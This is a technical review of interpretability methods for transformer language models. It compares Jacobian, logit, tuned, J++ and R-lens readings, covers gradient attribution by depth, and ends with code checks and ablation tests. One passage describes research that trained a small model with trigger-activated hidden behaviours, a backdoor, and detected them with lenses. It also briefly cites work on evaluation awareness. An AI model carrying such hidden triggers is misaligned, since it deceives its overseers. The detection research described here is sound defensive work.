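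The table takes much more of the model into account than those direct comparisons, but its scores don't depend on the rest of the prompt. "Dog" gets the same score for "barking" in "Can you stop the dog from" as in "The hot dog stand was". It also gets the same score whether it is the previous token or 100 tokens back. If we add up the scores of a prompt's words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same total.

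In the two-token model, if the average target vector at the first position is (1, 0), a first token with embedding (1, 0) scores 1 regardless of the second token. When the second token is (0, 1), setting the first token's embedding to zero lowers the logit by 1.5. When the second token is also (1, 0), setting the first to zero lowers the logit by only 0.5, because the second position can attend to itself instead. The table's score of 1 happens to be the average of these two effects, but it differs from each by 0.5.

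The table has only one entry for the effect of "Bob" on "Bob", so it can't distinguish the first "Bob" in the prompt about Alice and Bob from the second, which triggers heads that suppress the name. At best, the table gives a baseline for a one-prompt score. If "dog" ranks high for "barking" by its target vector but low in the table, something in this context probably made "dog" matter. We should compare rankings rather than raw numbers, since the table combines effects on many later positions and leaves out the final normalisation.

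### Comparing the three lenses

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues also uses one matrix per layer, plus a constant vector called the bias. Belrose and colleagues train both so that the readings match the model's final next-token distribution as closely as possible, whereas the Jacobian lens involves no training on the output.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a concept that neither appears in the prompt nor is the next token. For example, when a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the concept is "Mars" and the answer is "red". The other kinds involved arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words, questions in other languages, and passages that hint at an idea without naming it. They based each lens's score on how high the concept ranked in its readings at the best layer.

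The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for the factual questions and the hinted ideas, and substantial for the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for the rhymes and the hinted ideas, where the next token was a line break or a full stop.

A lens might find a concept without finding the direction the model uses, so they also intervened on the model's state. To ablate a concept, they removed the part of the state along a lens's vector for it and measured how much the output distribution changed. On the factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the distribution about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each concept's vector the state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. For example, swapping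 "Mars" with another planet should change the answer to that planet's colour. Swaps using the Jacobian lens's vectors changed the answer as intended substantially more often than swaps using the other lenses' vectors, in all three sizes of Claude model they tried.

The order reversed when they compared each lens's readings with the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens was closest at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the furthest away, doing worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

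### Is poor next-token agreement a defect?

Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect" because, they argue, the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal or influence the computation behind it.

Some of their other results support this. In roughly the first third of the network, removing the tuned lens's bias makes its readings almost identical to the logit lens's. The bias is the same for every input, so the tuned lens was predicting better there without extracting more information from the state. The Jacobian lens was also unlikely to match the next token closely, because it averages over all later positions and its default version for Sonnet 4.5 stops one block before the end. Gurnee and colleagues left out the last block because including it sometimes added noise, and they suggest that it specialises in calibrating next-token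 predictions.

But the concept test favours their conclusion by design. They chose concepts that differ from the next token, so a lens that puts the next token first must rank the concept lower. The ablations and swaps are better evidence because they measure effects on the model, not just how a lens ranks tokens.

If there were a tradeoff between predicting the next token and finding concepts, changing the lens to improve one should make the other worse. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured both for several versions of the lens on Qwen3-8B, an open model, fitting each version on the same 200 examples. They scored next-token prediction by the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, at which the lens ranked the text's next token first. They scored concept finding by the number of layer-position pairs at which an intermediate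 concept was in the top ten.

| Jacobians included in the average | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of positions | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| The strongest 20% of pairs | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| The strongest 1% of pairs | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Only effects on the same position | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Only effects on later positions | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping only the effects on the same position does show a trade-off, with slightly better next-token prediction but fewer concepts. Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs improves both scores, and keeping only later positions worsens both. So some of the disagreement with the next token looks like avoidable noise. However, the next-token scores barely vary, and a count of layers that averages around 1 is a crude measure of agreement with a whole distribution.

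I think the paper is right that poor agreement isn't evidence against using the lens to read concepts, but it is evidence against using the lens to explain a next-token logit. If the lens gives "barking" a low score at a layer where the model's remaining computation leads to a high logit, the lens's vectors are a poor guide to why the logit was high.

This distinction also matters for replications. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The correct answer is what the model should produce next, so this test resembles the one on which the Jacobian lens also did worst at Anthropic. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, looked instead for intermediate concepts in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and found that the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of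 tasks. For a French prompt about the season after summer, the Jacobian lens ranked the English words "season" and "summer" first or second at layers where the logit lens ranked them around 1,000th or lower. The chapter didn't repeat the interventions, so it doesn't show whether the vectors affect a small model's output as much.

### What the average estimates

Each derivative is valid only for small changes, but Yan and colleagues give a case where it makes sense to apply an average of derivatives to a whole state. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve, then the average Jacobian is the best linear predictor of the output in the least-squares sense.

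The argument is easiest to follow with a single number h that has a smooth probability density p. Let f(h) be the output. Integration by parts gives

average of f′(h) = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh

as long as f(h)p(h) vanishes far from the centre. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the derivative of the density is p′(h) = −p(h)(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

average of f′(h) = average of f(h)(h − μ)/σ² = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

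which is the slope of the least-squares line through the points (h, f(h)). For vectors, the same steps lead to

J̄ = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

For example, let f(h) = h³ and let h follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative is 3h², whose average is 3. The least-squares slope is the average of h⁴, which is also 3, even though f is far from a straight line.

The two slopes can differ a lot for other distributions. For the Laplace distribution at its standard scale, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, the average derivative of h³ is 6 and the least-squares slope is 12. Least squares gives a lot of weight to rare, extreme values, where h³ is steep. Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption because a few entries of a transformer's states are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the gap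 between the two slopes and find that the gap shrinks towards the output.

Another difficulty is that the theorem treats the output as a function of one state, but the output also depends on the states at other positions in the prompt, and these tend to vary together. Suppose the output is h + c, where c is the state at another position and rises by 1 on average when h rises by 1. The Jacobian with respect to h is 1, because it holds c fixed, but the least-squares slope is 2. The two agree again if all the states are jointly Gaussian and the regression includes all of them. So even for Gaussian states, the Jacobian lens isn't simply a regression of the output on one state, and it arguably still measures causal effects, whereas the tuned lens measures correlations.

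Ostrow and colleagues describe the average without assuming anything about the distribution. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J̄v is the product of three numbers: the average size of the direction's effect on the output, how consistent that effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. The last two lie between 0 and 1. If a direction's effects on different prompts cancel out, as in Section 1's example, its consistency across contexts is 0 and the lens can't detect it, however large the effects are. Ostrow and colleagues tested four open models, and in all of them the lens's leading directions were more consistent than random directions on held-out text.

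None of these three numbers measures how much of the state lies along the direction. A lens vector can therefore account for very little of a state and still strongly affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues split Sonnet 4.5's representations of various concepts into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens vectors typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. When they swapped in another item using only the lens-vector part, that item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

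### The J++-lens and the R-lens

If some of the Jacobians in the average are mostly noise, we can try to give them less weight. The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey published in 2026, does this by sorting the positions first. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method groups each layer's states into eight clusters of similar states, averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster, and combines the eight averages:

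J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

Here each w is a single number that weights one cluster. Ayonrinde and Lindsey fit these weights so that the lens reads out the hidden step in a set of labelled questions. For example, one question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the hidden step is "heart". Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights, whereas the ordinary average would weight each cluster by its share of the positions. The method also computes the Jacobians with relevance propagation. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading a state takes no longer than before.

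A negative weight means that J⁺⁺ is no longer an average, and the least-squares theorem no longer applies to it. Fitting the weights also makes the lens depend on examples of the readings its designers wanted, which is part of what the Jacobian lens was meant to avoid.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested the J++-lens on a task unrelated to those examples. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to have hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. They then found the main directions in the difference between the model's weights before and after this training, and decoded them into words with each lens. For the whale behaviour, the highest-ranked word about whales came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and 1st with the J++-lens.

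The J++-lens ranked the relevant words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the typical rank within a layer in 10 settings, but it also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, so its combined ranking rarely improved. Results were mixed when the researchers decoded differences between the two models' states instead of their weights. All of these results come from one small model, and we can't tell from the comparison whether the clusters, the fitted weights or the relevance propagation made the difference.

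The R-lens, introduced in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, differs from the J-lens only in its backward pass. It still takes the plain average over positions and prompts, but computes the Jacobians with essentially the same frozen backward pass as RelP, in which attention keeps its ordinary derivatives.

The R-lens found more intermediate concepts than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest model of each of the two types tested, and its lead grew with model size. Most of the improvement was in the early layers. For example, at an early layer on the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy on 30 factual questions much more than removing the Jacobian lens's or logit lens's direction.

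The R-lens's largest lead was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that sends each token to a selection of feed-forward networks. For models of this kind, the R-lens freezes the weights that choose between the networks. Where one network is always active, it also multiplies that network's output by a constant, for which the researchers tried several values. The Jacobian lenses came from the standard fitting code, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which supplies both lenses for eight models, so some of the R-lens's lead on such models may come from the extra tuning. The R-lens also did better on all but the smallest of the dense models, which give a cleaner comparison because they have no such choice of networks.

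## How reliability changes with depth

The R-lens improved on the ordinary Jacobian lens mostly in the early layers, which are also the farthest from the output. "Depth" could mean the layer at which we read a state, the number of layers through which we carried a vector back, or the number of layers in the whole model, and each could affect reliability differently.

Within a single model, reading an earlier layer requires carrying the vector back through more layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2, a lens vector for the state after layer 12 has crossed 36 layers. If the lens works badly there, the state may contain little to read, or the method may be unreliable over 36 layers. Input attribution always ends at the embeddings, so its target vectors cross 48 layers in this model but only 12 in the smallest GPT-2.

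### Exact slopes with a limited range

The chain rule is exact, so a target vector computed on one prompt is the correct gradient, apart from rounding error, however many layers it crosses. But the range of changes over which it predicts well can shrink as it crosses more layers. Suppose each layer squares its input, the original input is 1, and we raise it by 0.01.

| Layers | Slope at the original input | Predicted rise in the output | Actual rise |
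|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.24 | about 26,600 |

The slope is correct in every row. To predict the effect of ten layers as accurately as that of one, we would have to shrink the step from 0.01 to about 0.00001.

Transformer layers are much gentler than the squaring layers in this example, because each one adds to its input instead of replacing it. If each layer doubled its input instead of squaring it, the prediction would be exact for a step of any size. Curvature therefore limits the range, and extra layers shrink it only to the extent that their curvature accumulates. Yan and colleagues likewise note that a single Jacobian is usable over a smaller range where the function curves more.

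Averaging over prompts could also make an early lens vector meaningless, even if the gradient on every single prompt is large. Suppose each layer passes a number on unchanged for 90% of prompts and flips its sign for the other 10%, independently of the other layers. On any one prompt, the slope across the whole stack is 1 or −1, so the input fully determines the output. But the average slope is 0.8 for one layer, 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 for ten layers and 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012 for thirty. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error of the average is about 0.03, so the estimate after thirty layers is almost pure noise.

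### The Jacobian lens from the first layer to the last

The most detailed layer-by-layer results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens at 25 evenly spaced layers, which they numbered by percentage of depth.

| Depth | Jacobian lens vectors | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Occupy few dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the logit lens's vectors | Noise from all three lenses |
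| 38–58% | Cosine with the logit lens's vectors climbs from near 0 to about 0.7 | The Jacobian lens starts to find intermediate concepts, and the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| 62–92% | Continue to approach the logit lens's vectors | The logit lens finds concepts too, and its readings converge with the Jacobian lens's |
| Last few layers | Cosine approaches 1 | All three lenses give the next token |

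On the question about the colour of the fourth planet, the Jacobian lens's top word was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

The early lens vectors lie in so few dimensions that they are nearly perpendicular to the unembedding vectors, which the logit lens uses. If the lens vectors occupy k of the state's d dimensions, and the unembedding vectors are spread evenly over all directions, the typical cosine between them can't be much larger than √(k/d).

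Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, give an idea of how small k might be. They computed the Jacobian of each layer in three open models, multiplied the Jacobians together and measured the effective rank of the product. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of a matrix's separate directions (its singular values), then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

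A matrix with n equally strong directions has an effective rank of n. The Jacobian in the earlier example, which multiplies one entry by 10 and the other by 0.1, has an effective rank of 1.001 because nearly all of its strength is in one direction.

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose states have d = 4,096 entries, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. With k = 7, the limit on the cosine is about 0.04. A similar drop in effective rank in Sonnet would explain what Gurnee and colleagues saw.

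A low effective rank also matters for attribution, because the target vectors for "barking" and "crying" at a given position would then be mixtures of much the same few directions. They could look almost identical until we subtract one from the other. However, Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token in isolation, so their Jacobians leave out any information that moves between positions. Even if the effective rank is low, a large change along one of the weaker directions could still alter the logit.

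Between 38% and 58% of Sonnet's depth, the Jacobian and logit lenses' vectors become more similar, but their top words still rarely match. Even at a cosine of 0.7, the top words can differ widely, because the part of one vector perpendicular to the other is about as long as the part parallel to it. The two lenses necessarily converge at the end, because the Jacobian becomes the identity matrix when no layers remain.

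Several other measurements changed at around the same depths. Through the first third of the network, the lens's scores were spread across the vocabulary much like random numbers. From about 38% depth, they concentrated on a few words, and the same word tended to stay on top across neighbouring positions. Near 92%, that persistence faded and the top word increasingly matched the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore place the useful range at roughly 38% to 92%. They add that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers makes it look sharper than it is.

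*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies this range by percentage of depth to a different model. That model has 63 fitted lens layers, so the range becomes layers 24 to 58. Fixing the layers in advance prevents researchers from picking those that suit their hypothesis, but it relies on the boundaries falling at the same percentages in every model.

The best layer may also depend on what we want to read. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses Jacobians averaged over prompts about a single relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. Layer 17, about halfway through the model, worked best for 15 of 28 relations, and the best layers for the others ranged from 5 to 23. Averaging over such similar prompts may keep more of the signal in early layers, because their Jacobians have more in common.

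### Is there anything to read in the early layers?

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the noise in the first third of the layers. These layers may contain concepts that the model could put into words, but in a form the lens can't read because the layers are so far from the output. Or they may not contain such concepts yet, because the model is still doing lower-level work such as parsing the sentence.

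They argue that lens vectors at the very first layer can't mean much, since the state there contains only the identity of the current token. This is right for intermediate concepts, because no lens could find "Mars" in the embedding of "planet" before attention has brought in the rest of the question. But the argument gets weaker with every layer of attention, so it doesn't explain why the noise lasts for a third of the network. It also doesn't apply to target vectors, because changing the embedding of "dog" can change the logit of "barking" even if the embedding doesn't encode whether the model will output "barking".

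Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the 38% boundary reflects something in the model itself, using an experiment that didn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the mixture from all of one country to all of the other, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the resulting state fell on the line between the states that the two pure embeddings produced.

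In the early layers, the state moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So the model starts to behave differently around the depth where the lens becomes readable. This makes it less likely that the boundary is purely an artefact of the lens, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the lens could read. When the country was unambiguous, its name started to appear in the lens's readings after only a few layers.

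Some of the noise seems to come from the lens. The R-lens gets better results in early layers, which shows that a different backward pass can find content that the ordinary one misses. *JLence*, a replication on small open models, also found that averaging over more text visibly reduced the noise in the shallower part of the range of layers where the lens works. Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much each accounts for probably depends on the model and the concept.

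The abrupt switch could be a problem for target vectors. If a prompt contains "France" and we mix in a little of "China", the middle layers barely change, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Replacing "France" completely would change those layers a great deal. The gradient could therefore predict almost no effect from a replacement that changes the answer. Gurnee and colleagues didn't compute gradients in this experiment, so we don't know how often this happens.

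### Error and influence by layer

Yan and colleagues measured how well the average Jacobian approximates the rest of the network at each layer of Qwen3-8B. They separated two sources of error: curvature, which no single matrix can reproduce, and the gap between the average Jacobian and the least-squares fit for states that aren't Gaussian.

In the earlier example of h³ with a standard normal h, the two slopes agree, so the second error is zero. But the average squared error of the line 3h is still 6, because the average of (h³ − 3h)² is 15 − 18 + 9. The total variance is 15, so even the best straight line leaves 40% of it unexplained.

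In Qwen3-8B, both errors and the lens's overall measured error were smaller in layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues conclude that large errors of both kinds cause the lens to fail in early layers. The trend fits that explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that early states contain little to read. An approximation is also bound to improve when there is less of the network left to approximate. Yan and colleagues add the squares of the two errors to get the total, which assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. They describe the work as still in progress.

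They then measured what they call Jacobian energy. For a starting position t and a later position t′, this is the squared size of the Jacobian between them:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h′ at position t′ / ∂h at position t‖²

The total energy was highest in the early layers and fell towards the output, so a change of a given size has more effect if we make it early. Scale may partly explain this. If early states are smaller, a change of length 1 is a larger share of the state, and the normalisation steps magnify it more. Dividing each change by the size of the state would compare layers more fairly.

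Most of the energy was also concentrated in a small share of the position pairs, and this concentration increased with depth. In later layers, the strongest effects were mostly those of a position on itself. Some positions also influenced many later ones, and others were influenced by many earlier ones.

Some of this concentration is unavoidable. In a prompt of 128 tokens, only 1.6% of the pairs connect a position to itself, but when no layers remain, those pairs must account for all the energy because there is no attention left to affect any other position. Each earlier layer adds more routes through attention by which one position can influence others. A target vector at the embeddings has to account for all of these routes, whereas one near the output mostly describes a position's effect on its own prediction.

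High energy also doesn't mean high reliability. When the Jacobian is large, a small change has a large effect, but we can't infer from this how far we can extrapolate or whether the effect is similar on other prompts.

### Changes that real text could produce

Whether Jacobians from different prompts agree may depend on which changes to the state we consider. A model's states lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full state space, and most points away from that surface correspond to no text. At each state, we can separate the tangent directions, which run along the surface, from the perpendicular ones. A small step in a tangent direction leads approximately to a state that some other text could produce.

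Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, split the Jacobian lens this way in Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. They estimated the tangent directions by carrying the differences between neighbouring token embeddings forward to the layer in question. A lens built from the tangent part of the Jacobian alone did substantially worse than the full lens, and much of the full lens's ability to find concepts came from the perpendicular part. They had expected the tangent part to contain most of the useful signal, since it describes changes that could actually occur.

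To find the reason, they measured how consistent the Jacobians were by comparing the size of the average matrix with the typical size of the individual matrices. This consistency is 1 if all the matrices are identical and 0 if they cancel out. Compared with the full Jacobian, the tangent part became less consistent in the middle and late layers, particularly in Qwen and LLaMA. The individual tangent parts were still large, but they increasingly cancelled out in the average.

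This trend explains why a tangent-only lens performs badly in the later layers, where most of the readable results in these tests appeared (from layer 20 onwards). It can't explain the noise in the Jacobian lens, which runs in the opposite direction and is worst in the early layers. The measure is also a ratio of the tangent part to the full Jacobian, so it could fall even if the full Jacobian became more consistent with depth.

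The results were different when Mackey and colleagues left the lens unchanged and kept only the tangent part of each state. On Qwen, this improved the readings on five of the six task sets and made no difference on the sixth, rhymes. On the other two models, it improved the readings on some tasks but worsened them on arithmetic. So a state's readable content often lies along the surface, even though reading it with the average Jacobian requires the other directions.

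When a target vector comes from one prompt, no averaging cancels its tangent part, but the vector still mixes tangent and perpendicular directions. The perpendicular part may contain a lot of information about changes that no text could cause, such as setting an embedding to zero. If we want to know what would happen if one word in the prompt were replaced with another, the dot product of the target vector with the difference between the two words' embeddings is more relevant than the target vector's length.

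### GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma

The failed replication on GPT-2 tested models with 124 and 355 million parameters. It compared how highly the logit lens and the Jacobian lens ranked each model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two were practically tied, with ranks of about 220. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it between 1st and about 43rd throughout.

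A programming error seems unlikely. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives it computed matched the effects of small changes to the network. Refitting the lens on 150 passages instead of the original 30 made almost no difference.

Skipping early positions in each passage mattered much more. With none skipped, the average rank in the early layers was 8,320. It improved to 1,937 when the first 16 positions were skipped and to 408 when the first 32 were. This twentyfold change suggests that a few unusual positions dominate the average in GPT-2's early layers. The logit lens still did better at every layer.

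For the reasons given earlier, these losses on next-token recovery are weak evidence about the Jacobian lens's ability to find concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens did worse at predicting later tokens too, which is harder to dismiss because it averages over effects on later positions. At layer 9 of the small model, its predictions for each of the next five tokens were worse by 8 to 9 nats. Nats are a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

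In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth. It was smaller than the small model's gap at every distance, although the author took its growth as a sign that the problem gets worse with scale. Log-probability also heavily penalises a lens for being confident in the wrong word, which might not matter if we only want a ranking.

*JLence* covers Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). For three of these models, it gives the share of positions where each lens's top word in the middle layers matched the model's own next token.

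| Model | Layers | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Middle layers | No better than the logit lens | As good or better |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19–26 | 11–14% | 6–8% |

On the two larger models, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens even at recovering the next token, though in Gemma the logit lens overtook it nearer the output. The Sonnet results showed the opposite through most of the network, but they came from comparing whole distributions, and a lens can pick the right top token more often while giving a worse distribution overall.

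*JLence* also tested a prompt whose answer is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between about 10th and 60th at layers 8 to 10. The logit lens ranked it around 50,000th or lower in the middle of the network and didn't find it until about layer 22. Layer 8 is about 29% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, so the Jacobian lens gave a readable result earlier than the 38% boundary in Sonnet would suggest. In Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens found it, with "France" close behind. This is only one prompt, but it is the kind of two-step question the lens was designed for.

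The interventions were less convincing. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the 40 main lens directions from layers 15 to 32 reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for the same number of random directions. For simpler, more automatic abilities, the reductions were 17.4% for lens directions and 42.9% for random ones. On this test, the lens directions were hardly more important for reasoning than random ones, whereas removing them from Sonnet had selectively damaged reasoning. But *JLence* removed a fixed set of directions on every prompt, while Gurnee and colleagues chose the most active ones each time, so the procedure may explain the difference as much as model size does.

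These replications only weakly support the idea that the lens needs a larger model. The online course's 0.8-billion-parameter model is smaller than any of the Qwen and Gemma models here, yet the Jacobian lens still found more concepts on it than the logit lens did. The models also differ in architecture and training data, and the tests measure different things. Anyone using the lens on a new model should plot its readings layer by layer on prompts with a known intermediate concept before deciding which layers to trust.

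### Stopping at a later layer

If a vector becomes less useful as we carry it back, we could stop partway and score the states at a later layer. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, tried this with RoBERTa, a 12-layer model related to BERT that they fine-tuned to classify text. They argue that early layers mostly process word order and grammar, so a score that covers only later layers should be more informative about the task.

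The calculation starts, as usual, by taking the dot product of each position's state at the chosen layer with the gradient of the class score, and setting negative results to zero. The resulting numbers are hard to assign to input tokens, because after the first attention layer a state no longer belongs to a single token.

The two-token model shows how the scores can credit the wrong token. If we stop just after its attention layer, the final state at the second position is (1.5, 1.25) and the carried vector is (1, 0), so their dot product is 1.5. The second position gets credit for the whole logit, even though all of it came from the first token. In a model like GPT-2, stopping after the last layer would always give full credit to the final word of the prompt, "from" in the dog example.

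Hou and Castanon solve this by decoding each state with the model's original output layer, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Each word that occurs in the input then receives a share of the state's score equal to the word's probability. For example, if a state has a score of 2 and decodes to "dull" with a probability of 0.6 and "film" with 0.3, "dull" receives 1.2 and "film" receives 0.6.

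They tested the scores by starting from a fully masked text, revealing the highest-scored words first and measuring the classifier's accuracy as more words appeared. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better.

| Scores | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.748 | 0.829 |
| Gradient times input at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.853 |
| Best later layer, with decoding | 0.867 (layer 7) | 0.895 (layer 6) |

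Scores from several middle layers beat those from the embeddings on both datasets. But the later-layer scores also used the extra decoding step, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from stopping early. The best layer also differed between the datasets, so we would need a way to choose it for a new task.

Decoding shows which words a state resembles, which may not be the words it came from. Two occurrences of the same word also share one score. The method suits RoBERTa because its training includes recovering the original word at each position, so its output layer can plausibly turn a state back into an input word. GPT-2's output layer instead predicts the next word. At a late layer, the state at "from" might decode to "barking", which isn't in the prompt, so the score couldn't be assigned to any input token.

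For a model of this kind, we could instead use ALTI-Logit's forward shares to trace the late states back to the input, although these shares don't account for which part of a state the later layers use.

### Does a deeper model give worse scores?

The RelP experiments, which compared gradient estimates with the true effects of patching, give rough evidence that input attribution doesn't become steadily less reliable as models get deeper, even though the target vectors have to cross more layers. The experiments included GPT-2 small (12 layers), Gemma2-2B (26), Qwen2-7B (28) and GPT-2 large (36), and the ordinary gradient's correlations didn't follow that order. For the residual stream, the two GPT-2 models had almost the same correlation, and the other two did worse. For feed-forward outputs, Gemma2-2B did best, and GPT-2 large did worse than GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 models are the closest match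 in design, but GPT-2 large is also wider, so depth may not explain the difference between them. All of these figures describe internal components on one task, so they don't directly measure the quality of input scores.

Fernando and Guitchounts also measured large differences between models of the same depth. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 entries, but the effective rank across all the layers was 6.7 in Llama and about 42 in OLMo. In Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, it was 5.9. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training, so most of the collapse came from training rather than the number of layers. A low effective rank isn't necessarily bad for attribution, because the output is then sensitive to few directions at the input, and a target vector could still predict the effects of changes along those directions well.

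None of these results shows whether greater total depth makes input scores less reliable. To test this, we would need models with the same width and training data but different numbers of layers. In each model, we would compare the target-vector scores with the measured effects of both small and large changes to the input tokens, to see whether the scores are accurate over a narrower range of changes in deeper models.

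## Testing the scores by removing tokens

We also compare the scores with the measured effects of removing tokens to find out whether to trust the scores on a particular model. The code has to be correct first, because a faulty backward pass returns scores that look as normal as correct ones.

### Checking the code

The most useful check compares the gradient with a finite difference, the change in the logit after a small change to the input. Choose a position t, a random direction u of length 1 and a small step ε. Run the model once with εu added to the embedding and once with it subtracted. If the code is correct,

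[z(xₜ + εu) − z(xₜ − εu)] / 2ε ≈ gₜ · u

For the first token of the two-token model, with u = (1, 0) and ε = 0.01, the left side is 1.91197 and the right side is 1.91198. Using only the upward step would give 1.9150. Stepping both ways cancels most of the error from curvature.

The direction should be random because a hand-picked one can miss some mistakes. Suppose the code multiplies w by the Jacobian instead of its transpose and returns (1.912, −0.206), when the correct target vector is (1.912, 0). A step along the first entry misses the error because that entry is the same in both vectors. A step along the second entry exposes it because the logit stays unchanged, while the incorrect vector implies that it should change.

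Rounding can hide the effect of a very small step. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a change of 0.01 in a logit of 15 is lost. The check is best run at 32-bit precision or higher, with several values of ε. If the code is correct, the two sides should agree over a range of steps and differ when ε is very small or very large.

A frozen backward pass should fail this check because it computes a different derivative by design. We can run the check with nothing frozen, then turn on freezing and confirm that the scores add up to the logit, apart from any biases.

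Indexing mistakes are also easy to catch if you add a word to the end of the prompt but keep explaining the logit at the original last position. The added word's target vector must be exactly zero, because no position attends to later ones.

For the Jacobian lens, we can replace the average Jacobian with the identity matrix and check that the readings match the logit lens, as the GPT-2 replication did. This tests the final normalisation and the output matrix but not the Jacobian. The identity matrix is its own transpose, so code with a missing transpose would still pass.

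### The ablation test

Correct code gives correct slopes, but a slope may be a poor guide to what happens when a word disappears. The ablation test measures this directly:

1. Record the log-probability of the target word on the full prompt.
2. Rank the prompt's tokens by score.
3. Replace the top 5% with zero vectors, run the model again and record the change in log-probability. Repeat with the top 10% and 20%.
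4. Combine the three changes into one number.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens.

If the scores are any good, removing the highest-scored tokens should hurt the prediction much more than removing random ones.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, so the three steps remove 1, 2 and 4 of them, with these changes in log-probability:

| Tokens removed | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
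| Highest-scored | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| Random | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which joins the points with straight lines and measures the area. Between 5% and 10% the average change is −1.1, and between 10% and 20% it is −1.8, so

AOPC = 0.05 × (−1.1) + 0.10 × (−1.8) = −0.235

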